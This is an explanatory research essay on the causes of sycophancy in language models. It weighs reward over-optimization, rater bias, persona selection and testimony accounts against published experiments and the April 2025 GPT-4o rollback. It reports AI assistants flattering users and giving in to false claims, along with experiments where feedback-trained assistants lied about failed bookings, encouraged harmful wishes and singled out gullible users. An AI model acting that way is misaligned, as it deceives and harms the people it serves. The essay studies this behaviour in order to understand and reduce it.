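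In a separate test, the researchers instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used different scorers to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful replies highest returned a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because the sample contained no truthful reply. Claude 2's reward model did so about 75% of the time. So in roughly half of the hardest cases, a truthful reply was available but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it. Even so, optimizing against the reward model made this deliberately sycophantic model less sycophantic overall.

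### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most evidence on over-optimization comes from laboratory models, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in a product. The company rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an earlier post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

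OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

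A calculation with invented numbers shows how a modest change in weights could do this, even if neither signal changes. Suppose that on prompts containing a false belief, the primary signal scores agreement 0.3 below correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 above. With all the weight on the primary signal, the tilt is −0.3. With 60% on the primary signal and 40% on the thumbs signal, it is −0.18 + 0.24, or +0.06. At a pressure of 5, a model that starts out agreeing in 20% of its replies would end at about 5% under the old weights and 25% under the new ones.

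The update's automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

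The positive A/B tests suggest that the model wasn't exploiting an error in the score. If users in the test really liked the replies, the thumbs signal measured their approval correctly, and the mistake was treating approval as quality. The public reaction doesn't contradict this, since a reply can please someone when it arrives and still bother them after a few days of similar replies, as with Liang and colleagues' shoppers.

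The episode is weaker evidence about causes than its fame suggests. OpenAI published no measurements and didn't report reversing the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed compared with memory, the newer data or their combination.

### Optimizing for users' approval directly

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied thumbs-up training under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones from the updated assistant.

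| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act the user is considering | A pleasant experience after the act | To leave out the risks |
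| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviours emerged within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The ratings themselves were the training signal, so there was no learned reward model whose errors the assistant could exploit. The experiment therefore shows that training on an accurate record of approval can still produce harmful behaviour when people approve of the wrong things.

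In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful support. Even at 2%, the assistant learned to give these users harmful support while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It could identify them from background information that described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The result held when the researchers removed the explicit description of gullibility.

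The reweighting formula from the previous section helps explain why a small minority isn't safe. In the ideal case, training changes the replies to each prompt according to the rewards on that prompt, so it doesn't matter how many other users would object. A real model shares its parameters across all prompts, so the other users' rewards might have outweighed those of such a small group, but at 2% they did not.

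Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target this way because the assistant usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

Ordinary tests often missed the problem. The harmful assistants frequently scored no worse than the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead.

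The researchers simulated the users and prompted them to reward harmful replies in these settings, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such users are. It shows that a model will learn to find them through ordinary training if they exist. A similar pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Can low-pressure sycophancy be over-optimization?

Some sycophancy appears after very little optimization, which largely rules out one form of over-optimization, extremal Goodhart, as its cause. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, which starts when optimization leaves the typical range. With best-of-2, the user sees one of two ordinary replies, so a strange reply is unlikely. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curves, quality is still rising at N = 2. Their formula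 for reinforcement learning doesn't help here, because they expect it to fail close to the starting model.

Regressional and causal Goodhart have no such threshold, and neither does a score that accurately reflects a preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues showed that even slight optimization pressure increases agreement if the reward model gives higher average scores to responses that agree with the user. Overall quality can improve at the same time, as in the poem example. This kind of sycophancy comes from a biased score rather than excessive optimization, so stopping training earlier would reduce it but not eliminate it.

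The two explanations predict different curves for sycophancy as optimization increases. If the average reward favours agreement, sycophancy should rise as soon as optimization begins. If the cause is a few overrated replies far from the typical range, sycophancy should rise late, as described in the previous section. Developers can look for this late rise by raising N in best-of-N selection, which requires no training.

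Neither curve explains sycophancy that is present before optimization begins. Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, and Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too. An approval score could have contributed before that point only if someone had used one to choose the example conversations for fine-tuning.

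## Can a model learn to agree with users before anyone rates it?

Researchers have proposed two ways a model could learn to agree with users without anyone rating a reply. In the first, a model learns from text how different kinds of people behave, and later training leads the assistant to act like an agreeable one. In the second, a model learns to use the claims in a passage to predict what comes next, so it tends to agree with whatever the user has asserted.

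### A character selected from many

A base model predicts text, and people write in very different ways. To continue a story in which a man must recommend a colleague for a job he wants himself, the model has to work out what he would write. The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, generalizes this idea by comparing a base model to a simulator that can produce many characters without being any of them.

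*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Even a base model can play a crude version of the Assistant if a developer has it continue a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant.

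For each training example, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) = P(character) × P(examples | character) / P(examples)

Suppose that after pretraining the model has three candidates for the assistant's character. The flatterer is polite and agrees with everything, the warm honest expert is polite but corrects mistakes, and the curt expert corrects them bluntly. The example conversations the model then trains on are polite and agreeable, and none of the users in them claims anything false.

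| Character | Starting share | Likelihood of the examples | Product | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Warm honest expert | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 44% |
| Curt expert | 50% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 12% |

The flatterer's share more than doubles even though no example endorsed a falsehood. The examples are strong evidence against curtness, which helps the flatterer as much as the warm expert, and the flatterer gains a little more because it is especially agreeable. If the flatterer endorses a user's false claim 90% of the time and each expert does so 5% of the time, the model's overall rate of endorsing false claims rises from 22% to 42%.

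Only examples in which the user is wrong clearly separate the flatterer from the warm expert. Suppose the developer adds an example in which the assistant politely corrects a false claim. If the flatterer would write that reply with probability 0.05 and each expert with probability 0.6, the flatterer's probability drops to 6% and the warm expert's rises to 73%. If the persona account is right, developers should care more about whether the examples include corrections than about how pleasant they are.

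Taken literally, this arithmetic overstates the effect of training. If the table's likelihoods describe a single example, each further example of the same kind multiplies the flatterer's odds against the warm expert by 1.5, so after twenty more the flatterer would be almost certain. Yet developers train on thousands of examples, and most assistants still correct many false claims. Real training sets presumably contain corrections, and in this example one correction offsets about six polite replies. Similar examples from the same source also provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples would. Marks and colleagues themselves think that equating fine-tuning with conditioning is somewhat too strong.

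### When one trait brings others with it

The best support for the persona account comes from experiments in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour much more broadly. Marks and colleagues describe one in which a model trained to write code with security holes then expressed a wish to harm people. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds claimed that the United States has 38 states. The training data didn't mention harming people or the number of states. But a person who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, and a person who uses old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

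The account also explains why a simple remedy called inoculation prompting works. Researchers kept the same insecure code in the training data but changed the users' requests to ask for it. The resulting model did not become broadly malicious. A helpful character would also write insecure code for someone who asked for it, so writing it is no longer evidence of malice.

The same remedy should work on the flatterer. If the users in the examples ask for flattery, all three characters would probably provide it, with likelihoods of 0.9 for the flatterer and 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. The flatterer's share then rises only from 20% to 23%.

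A simpler explanation also fits the inoculation result. The model may have learned to write insecure code when asked, without any change of character, and nobody asked for it in the later tests. The bird name result is harder to explain this way, because the model's answers changed on a subject the training didn't cover.

None of these results is about sycophancy, though researchers who trained models to sound warmer did find that they agreed with users more.

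Training on descriptions of a behavior can also change how a model behaves. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If sycophancy works the same way, articles complaining that chatbots flatter their users could make later chatbots more likely to flatter. This is an inference from the persona account, but Marks and colleagues cite a study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text produced a worse-behaved assistant.

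### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look inside a model for a tendency to flatter. While processing text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait. Researchers can typically find one by comparing the activations on text that displays the trait with those on text that doesn't. Adding the vector to the activations during a conversation makes the model display the trait more strongly.

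Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found such vectors for sycophancy, evil and a tendency to hallucinate. Training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation could each strengthen or weaken them. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training can shift a model's character much as a prompt does.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that the vectors form within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3 7B's pretraining. Vectors from pretraining could still steer the finished assistant, although their details kept changing as pretraining continued.

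Finding a representation of flattery early in pretraining is weaker evidence about the origin of sycophancy than it may seem. A model needs some such representation to predict the speech of a flatterer in a novel, so finding one shows that the model can portray a sycophant, but not whether the assistant is one. The persona account also needs evidence that later training increases the use of this representation.

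Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They measured how strongly the training data of three open model families activated a sycophancy vector, and in each family the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They treat this evidence as suggestive because a dataset can activate the vector without making the model more sycophantic.

### Playing agreeable people

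If the assistant is a character, giving the model a different character should change how much it agrees with users. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested this on 13 small open models in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote 275 character descriptions of 50 to 100 words, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire for each character to give the character an agreeableness score. The model then played the character while replying to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and invited agreement, for example by adding "Don't you agree?"

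Shah and colleagues scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. More agreeable characters agreed with users more in 9 of the 13 models. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and agreement with users | Average agreement score, no character | Average agreement score, playing characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
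| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The correlations support the persona account, because describing a character was enough to change how often these models agreed with users, without any training. More surprisingly, the other two columns show that in all nine models with a positive correlation, the average character agreed with users less than the model did with no character description. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 99% of Shah and colleagues' characters, including the kind mediators, agreed less than the default assistant.

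One explanation is that later training selected an unusually agreeable character for the assistant. Another is that it gave the assistant a habit of agreeing that has little to do with character, and playing someone else interrupts that habit. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it tested only assistants that had finished training.

It also measured agreement more than sycophancy, since many of the prompts were about ethics, politics and personal choices, where agreeing with a user isn't necessarily an error. A program assigned the scores by matching keywords and patterns, which may misread polite disagreement. The abstract reports a difference of up to 2.33 standard deviations between the more and less agreeable characters, but the largest in the results is 1.28.

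### A user's claim as testimony

The second explanation, which doesn't involve a character, is that a passage that states an answer usually continues in line with it. If someone in an online quiz thread writes that the answer is B, the thread is more likely to settle on B. A model trained to predict such text should therefore shift towards the claims it reads, much as a sensible person gives some weight to other people's testimony.

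In the peach example, suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to California growing the most peaches and 10% to Georgia. A user writes that it is Georgia. If users are three times as likely to write this when it is true as when it is false, the odds on Georgia rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. The model should lower its confidence in California but still give it as the answer. Now suppose the claim comes from an agricultural statistician, who is 20 times as likely to make it when it is true as when it is false. The probability of Georgia rises to 69%, and the model should change its answer. On the testimony account, a sycophantic model gives the user's guess too much weight, roughly as much as it should give the statistician's report.

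Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) defend a version of this account in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They assume only that a claim influences a model more when it appears better supported, not that models follow Bayes' rule.

They tested four recent assistants, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on multiple-choice questions that each assistant could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question and varied who made the claim. The assistants followed false claims from other people as well as from the user, and claims from an expert or a reference work influenced them far more than the user's opinion did. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, assistants that changed their answer sided with the source more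 often than with the user.

An unsupported claim from the user still moved the assistants more than the same claim from a neutral third party. To explain this, the testimony account would need a further assumption, such as that users usually know more about their own questions than strangers do. A learned tendency to seek the user's approval would explain it more directly.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tried to remove the assistant's incentive to please the user. They told it in one condition that the user would see its answer, and in the other that only a private grader would. They said in both conditions that its score depended only on accuracy. The assistant moved towards the user's wrong answer by a similar amount in each.

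This experiment is good evidence that assistants can agree even when they don't expect the user to read the reply, but much weaker evidence about training. An assistant that learned to agree because raters rewarded agreement might do so whoever is reading, since its training never required it to check who was. All four assistants had finished training, so the experiment can't show when in training they learned to follow claims.

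### Removing deference also removes useful updating

If deference to users is part of a general tendency to learn from text, reducing one should reduce the other. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found this pattern across assistants. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Testing only false claims from users would make Opus 5 look much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 without showing how rarely it accepts a good correction.

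They then changed the weights of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using 512 cases in which a model had given in to a user, they identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to giving in but mattered little for ordinary answers. Setting these to zero reduced sycophancy on new questions and with new wordings, and had little effect on reading, factual recall and coding. It also made the models less willing to accept claims from experts and reference works, including claims that would have corrected a mistake.

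Repeating the search with cases about reliable sources and no users found about a third of the same 1,000 weights. Two searches on different samples of user cases shared 70–85% of their weights, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete. The change had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or excessive validation in personal matters, so the shared mechanism seems to cover agreement with mistaken factual claims but not every form of sycophancy.

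### How much of this is testimony?

The finished models in these experiments could have learned to trust sources at any stage of training, so Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also tested base models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They placed a sentence naming one of the options before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model towards that option. Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as almost always wrong. Nobody had rated these models' replies, so they must have learned this from text.

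Yao and colleagues also included a sentence that only mentions an option, "One of the listed options is B." It adds no information, because every question already lists its options, but it moved the models' answers between half as much and just as much as the professor's statement did. Much of what looks like trust in testimony is therefore a simpler effect, in which any word in a prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer.

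Their results also pose another problem for the testimony account. A user who insisted on an answer swayed both base and finished models more than a professor who simply stated one. Insisting adds little evidence, so a good judge of testimony would trust the professor more. Base models seem to have learned to weigh testimony only roughly, giving too much weight to forceful wording.

Whether a model changes its answer also depends on how sure it was. Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the log-odds of its own answer over the suggested one, and the answer changes only when the push from a claim is at least as large as that lead. In the peach example, California's lead is ln 9, or 2.2, so the user's push of ln 3, or 1.1, doesn't change the answer, but the statistician's push of ln 20, or 3.0, does. Later training greatly increased the leads, so finished models often followed a suggestion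 less than their base models did, although they hadn't learned to discount it. A developer who counts only changed answers could mistake these larger leads for better judgment about which suggestions to trust.

### What a model does with facts about the user

The personalization experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is relevant to both explanations because it changed the text before the user's message but not the models' weights. They gave 14 finished assistants 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person and containing a claim that called for correction or caution. The table shows how often the assistants agreed inappropriately, compared with when they received the message alone.

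| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| Profile of somebody else | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |

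The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 assistants, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini.

According to the persona account, personal details make a conversation read more like one between friends, and a friend is more likely to take the user's side. This fits the small rise after a personal conversation, even one with a different person. But the profile describes the user, not the assistant, so the experiment tests the idea only indirectly. The persona account also doesn't explain why somebody else's profile had so little effect.

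The testimony account explains that result better. A profile that fits the claim may make it more believable, as when a user who gives medical advice turns out to be a nurse, while a stranger's profile adds nothing. It doesn't explain another of their findings as well. With no profile, assistants agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, but only 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. Being closed to disagreement isn't evidence that a person is right. More confident wording in those messages could explain some of the gap, but the pattern looks more like avoiding conflict than weighing evidence.

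Approval training could also produce all of these effects. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, an assistant trained on users' ratings learned to identify from background details which users would reward harmful support. Repeating the personalization test on base models, and on models trained only to imitate example conversations, would show whether the effect exists before anyone rates the model's responses.

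### Can the persona account be wrong?

A persona account is easy to fit to a result after the fact. If fine-tuning makes a model sycophantic, one can say the examples selected a flatterer, and if it doesn't, one can say they selected an honest expert. The Bayesian example has the same weakness, because nobody has measured the personas' starting shares. If the flatterer starts at 2% and the warm expert at 48%, the same examples raise the flatterer's share to only 5%.

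Marks and colleagues discuss how to treat cases that don't fit the persona account. Suppose a character in a story claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have intended the mistake, may not have known better, or may have chosen the number for an unrelated purpose, such as a coded message. They count only the last kind of case as evidence against the account. They attribute odd errors by real assistants, such as denying and then affirming that 3 + 5 is 8, to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. This is reasonable for arithmetic, but it leaves few observations that could refute the account.

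To test fairly whether training changes a model's character, researchers could find the sycophancy vector in a base model, measure how strongly several sets of example conversations activate it, and predict which sets will make the model most sycophantic before training on any of them. The assistant should endorse false claims equally often in every set, since a model can learn to do that by imitation alone. If a model trained on pleasant conversations without false claims still endorsed such claims, and the vector predicted how much, a change of character would be a good explanation.

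### Ratings can do the selecting

The persona account isn't necessarily a rival to explanations based on approval, because preference optimization can itself select a character. Suppose the starting model is a mixture of characters, where character c has share P(c). Preference optimization multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr)/Z, so the character's new share is

P(c) × m_c / Z

where m_c is the average of e^(βr) over that character's replies. This is the Bayesian update with m_c in place of the likelihood. If the flatterer always endorses the peach claim and the experts always correct it, the flatterer's share grows exactly as the endorsing replies did in the earlier example, from 20% to 65% at a pressure of 5.

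The persona account predicts how ratings on one prompt affect replies to others, but it adds nothing to the formula for a single prompt. If ratings of replies about peaches make the flatterer more likely, the assistant should also praise bad poems more, even though nobody rated a reply about poems. Capitulation spread in a similar way in Blank and colleagues' experiment, but DPO would produce that result whether or not the writers of the replies have characters.

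Sycophancy seems to begin before the preference stage. Yang and colleagues found that, after supervised fine-tuning, the models they tested already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as they would after the preference stage. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lines of open models and found that most already gave in to users before any post-training, which then raised or lowered the rate.

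Human approval could still have influenced a model before those stages, through example conversations written by earlier assistants and chatbot conversations now found in web text. Marks and colleagues think that information about earlier chatbots already influences the characters that current assistants play. A model can therefore pick up agreeable behaviour before anyone rates it, partly because people rated its predecessors. Base models trained only on text from before such chatbots became common would not have this influence.

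### How much of the behaviour is the character's?

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. On what they call the operating system view, the model only simulates characters, and any goals belong to those characters. On the opposite view, the model has its own goals and only plays the part of the Assistant. People online often draw this second view as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

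Some evidence counts against the simplest version, in which a finished assistant is still a pure predictor of text. In one test, researchers wrote a user's message that promised the assistant a task it liked if a coin came up heads and one it disliked if the coin came up tails, stopping just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences had affected how the model completed the user's message. Marks and colleagues note that several views can explain this, including one in which the assistant character's traits affect everything the model writes.

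A middle possibility, more relevant to sycophancy, is that training might produce a simple mechanism, called a router, that chooses among characters. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the router could switch to whichever character engages each user, even if no character wants to be engaging. In the case of opinion mimicry, a conservative user would talk to a sincere conservative character and a socialist user to a sincere socialist one. Every character would be honest, but the assistant as a whole would still tell people what they want to hear. Checking each character's honesty separately would not reveal this, so developers have to compare the replies that different users get to the same question.

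## Which forms of sycophancy does each explanation predict?

Every explanation so far can account for an assistant that agrees when a user wrongly says Georgia grows the most peaches. They differ more on other forms of sycophancy, such as overpraising a poem or taking the user's side in a quarrel.

In the table, "strong" means that the mechanism would produce that form of sycophancy by itself, "weak" that it needs some further condition, and "none" that it gives no reason to expect the form. These ratings are inferences from how each mechanism works, and they assume that paid raters rather than users label the responses.

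| Form | Belief-matching | Partial observability | Over-optimization | Persona | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion mimicry | Weak: rewards the majority view, whoever asks | Weak: only if raters treat the user's view as evidence | Weak: only if the score overrates agreement | Strong: a flatterer shares the user's views | Weak: an opinion is thin evidence |
| Answer deference | Strong: raters share common errors | Strong: raters miss the error | Weak: only if the score overrates agreement | Strong: a flatterer accepts suggestions | Strong: a suggestion is evidence |
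| Capitulation | Weak: only if raters share the objection | Weak: a bare objection tells raters little | Weak: only if the score overrates apologies | Strong: a flatterer backs down | Strong: an objection is evidence |
| Inflated feedback | None: raters have no earlier view of the work | Weak: only for work that raters can't judge | Strong: praise can keep growing | Strong: a flatterer praises | None: authorship is not evidence of quality |
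| Social validation | Weak: only if raters approve of the conduct | Strong: raters read only the user's account | Strong: sympathy can keep growing | Strong: a flatterer takes the user's side | Weak: the account is evidence, but no reason for warmth |

### Popular mistakes and unpopular opinions

What belief-matching teaches depends on how many raters share the user's view. Suppose a share s of raters hold the belief in the user's message, and every rater picks the reply that fits their own belief 90% of the time. The agreeing reply then wins with probability

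0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

If a user thinks Georgia grows the most peaches and 70% of raters think so too, the agreeing reply wins 66% of comparisons. If a user wants cities to ban private cars and only 20% of raters do, the agreeing reply wins 26%. If an assistant starts out agreeing with each claim in 20% of its replies, training at a pressure of 1 would raise its agreement about peaches to 33% and cut its agreement about cars to 8%.

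Raters like these would train an assistant to repeat popular mistakes and argue against unpopular opinions. An assistant that echoes a minority view must have learned to do so some other way.

One finding from the preference data also suggests that belief-matching is not the only cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating replies when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. A wish to avoid upsetting the user could explain this, but a rater's own opinion of the claim doesn't obviously do so.

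### Convincing errors and endless praise

Partial observability predicts convincing mistakes in hard subjects, whether or not the user suggested them. Suppose a rater manages to check a reply with probability v, scoring it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and otherwise scores it by how convincing it sounds. A correct but awkward explanation of a tax rule scores 0.5 for convincingness, and a fluent wrong one scores 0.8. The correct reply averages v + 0.5 × (1 − v) and the wrong one averages 0.8 × (1 − v), so the wrong one scores higher when v is below about 23%.

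Raters will check simple sums often enough for the correct reply to win. They may not check answers about tax law, medicine or a large program often enough, so a convincing wrong reply can win. This counts as sycophancy only when the user's own claim makes the wrong reply convincing, which is often true when the assistant defers to a user's answer and almost always true in personal disputes.

Over-optimization exaggerates any quality that the score overrates, not agreement in particular. Its extremal form occurs only when training can push that quality beyond anything raters saw. An assistant can keep adding compliments or sympathy to a reply, but it can accept a given wrong answer only once. Over-optimization should therefore produce gushing replies more than factual errors.

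### Do the forms move together?

If an agreeable character causes sycophancy, every form of it rises and falls with that character's share of the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, training on polite conversations raised the flatterer's share from 20% to 44%. Suppose the flatterer gives up correct answers 90% of the time and the experts do so 10% of the time. Capitulation then rises by 0.24 × 0.8, or about 19 percentage points. If the flatterer overpraises weak poems 95% of the time and the experts 30%, inflated feedback rises by about 16 points. Training that makes the flatterer less likely would lower both.

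Ratings have no such constraint. Raters can reward praise and punish false agreement in the same week, and the assistant can learn both lessons.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers some support for the persona prediction. Its measure of sycophancy has three facets, and models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three in every study, though this isn't very surprising because the prompt asked for sycophancy in general. More usefully, people tended to view an assistant more favourably when it scored high on excitement, but not when it scored high on obsequiousness. Training on approval should therefore increase excitement more than obsequiousness, while a change of character should increase both.

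Comparisons between finished models fit the persona account less well. Syco-bench, a test suite by Duffy, measures whether a model picks the user's side, mirrors the user, judges a text by who wrote it and accepts delusions. According to *PARROT* (2025), scores on these tests correlate only weakly across models (r below 0.3). If some models had a stronger flatterer persona, they should score higher on all four tests. However, noisy tests would also produce weak correlations.

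Different forms of sycophancy can even move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues found that capitulation fell between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in all three of their model families, while opinion mimicry and social validation rose. Training can't produce that pattern just by making the model play a single flattering character more often. It could if the model has several characters to draw on and training favours a warm expert who sympathizes freely but stands by the facts. But if the explanation allows a character for every combination of traits, it no longer predicts that the forms move together.

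### Why testimony doesn't explain praise

On the testimony account, a user's suggested answer is weak evidence and a textbook's is strong. But people write both good and bad poems, so "I wrote this poem" is no evidence of quality and shouldn't change how the model rates the poem.

Sharma and colleagues tested assistants' feedback on maths solutions, arguments and poems. The comments often became more positive when users said they really liked the text, and also when they said they had written it. Treating the user's opinion as testimony can explain part of the first result, because the fact that a reader likes a poem is some evidence that it is good. It can't explain why saying they wrote a maths solution would lead to more positive comments. A tendency to please the user, learned from ratings or as part of a character, explains both results.

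### Predictions about strength

The explanations also differ on what should make sycophancy stronger or weaker. Explanations that share a cell in the next table make the same prediction about a factor, so testing that factor alone can't distinguish between them.

| As this increases | More sycophancy | Less sycophancy | No particular change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization pressure | Belief-matching and partial observability (from the start); over-optimization (late) | | Persona, testimony |
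| Difficulty of checking, for the rater | Partial observability | | Belief-matching, over-optimization, persona, testimony |
| The model's confidence in its own answer | | Belief-matching, partial observability, over-optimization, testimony | Persona |
| Share of labels that users give to their own conversations | Belief-matching | Partial observability (in personal disputes) | Over-optimization, persona, testimony |
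| Credibility of the source | Partial observability, testimony | | Belief-matching, over-optimization, persona |
| Size of the assistant | Partial observability, persona | Testimony | Belief-matching, over-optimization |

Varying optimization pressure can't distinguish belief-matching from partial observability. Both change which reply raters choose, and the same choices produce the same bias in the reward and the same growth in sycophancy. A rise late in optimization would point to over-optimization instead. The table treats a persona as something the model has before optimization begins, but if ratings select for that persona, its share grows along the same curve as the share of endorsing replies.

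The row on difficulty assumes that everything else stays fixed, but in real questions other things change with difficulty. Usually, when a question is hard, raters can't check the answer and are more likely to share the user's mistake, and the model is less sure of its own answer. A rise in sycophancy with difficulty therefore fits belief-matching, partial observability and testimony equally well. Researchers could separate these explanations with questions that the model knows well but raters can't check quickly, such as the date of an obscure treaty, and questions that raters can check easily but the model finds hard, such as the number of words in a long paragraph. Partial observability predicts more sycophancy on the treaty question, and testimony predicts more on the word count.

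Almost every explanation predicts that a confident model will be less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues point out that preference optimization has hardly anything to amplify when a model is sure of its answer whatever the user says. Similarly, a model that treats the user's claim as evidence won't change its answer if that answer has a large enough lead. If a model gives the user's wrong answer 10% of the time, multiplying the odds of that answer by 7.6 raises its share to 46%, whether the multiplier comes from training or from the weight the model gives to the user's claim.

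If sycophancy is flattery, an assistant should agree with users even when it knows they are wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants sometimes dropped a correct answer after stating high confidence in it, which fits this explanation, although a model's stated confidence may not match how sure it is. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often models gave up a position on economics questions as their uncertainty increased, with users who claimed different levels of expertise. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, greater claimed expertise raised only the baseline rate of yielding. In GPT-5.4, it raised only the extra yielding that came with uncertainty, as we would expect if the model treats the user's claim as evidence. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it raised both. How much models yield out of a habit of agreeing, and how much because they treat the user's claim as evidence, seems to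 vary between models.

Hiring expert raters would test the approval explanation as a whole but wouldn't separate belief-matching from partial observability, because experts both hold fewer misconceptions and can check more. Having users label replies to their own messages would separate them better. Belief-matching predicts that this would increase sycophancy, as in the author-coupling conjecture. Partial observability predicts less undeserved sympathy in personal disputes, because users know what they left out of their accounts, though they may still enjoy the sympathy. The persona and testimony explanations give the rater no role, so a large effect in either direction would count against both as complete explanations.

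### Does it matter who makes the claim?

The testimony explanation predicts more deference to better sources. So does partial observability, because raters who can't check a claim may trust one that comes with a citation, and training would pass that trust on to the model. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that instruction tuning and preference optimization have a similar effect by rewarding cooperation with whatever the prompt contains. It found that who was said to hold a belief (human experts, friends or other language models) could outweigh the information in the claim, for moral judgments as well as factual questions.

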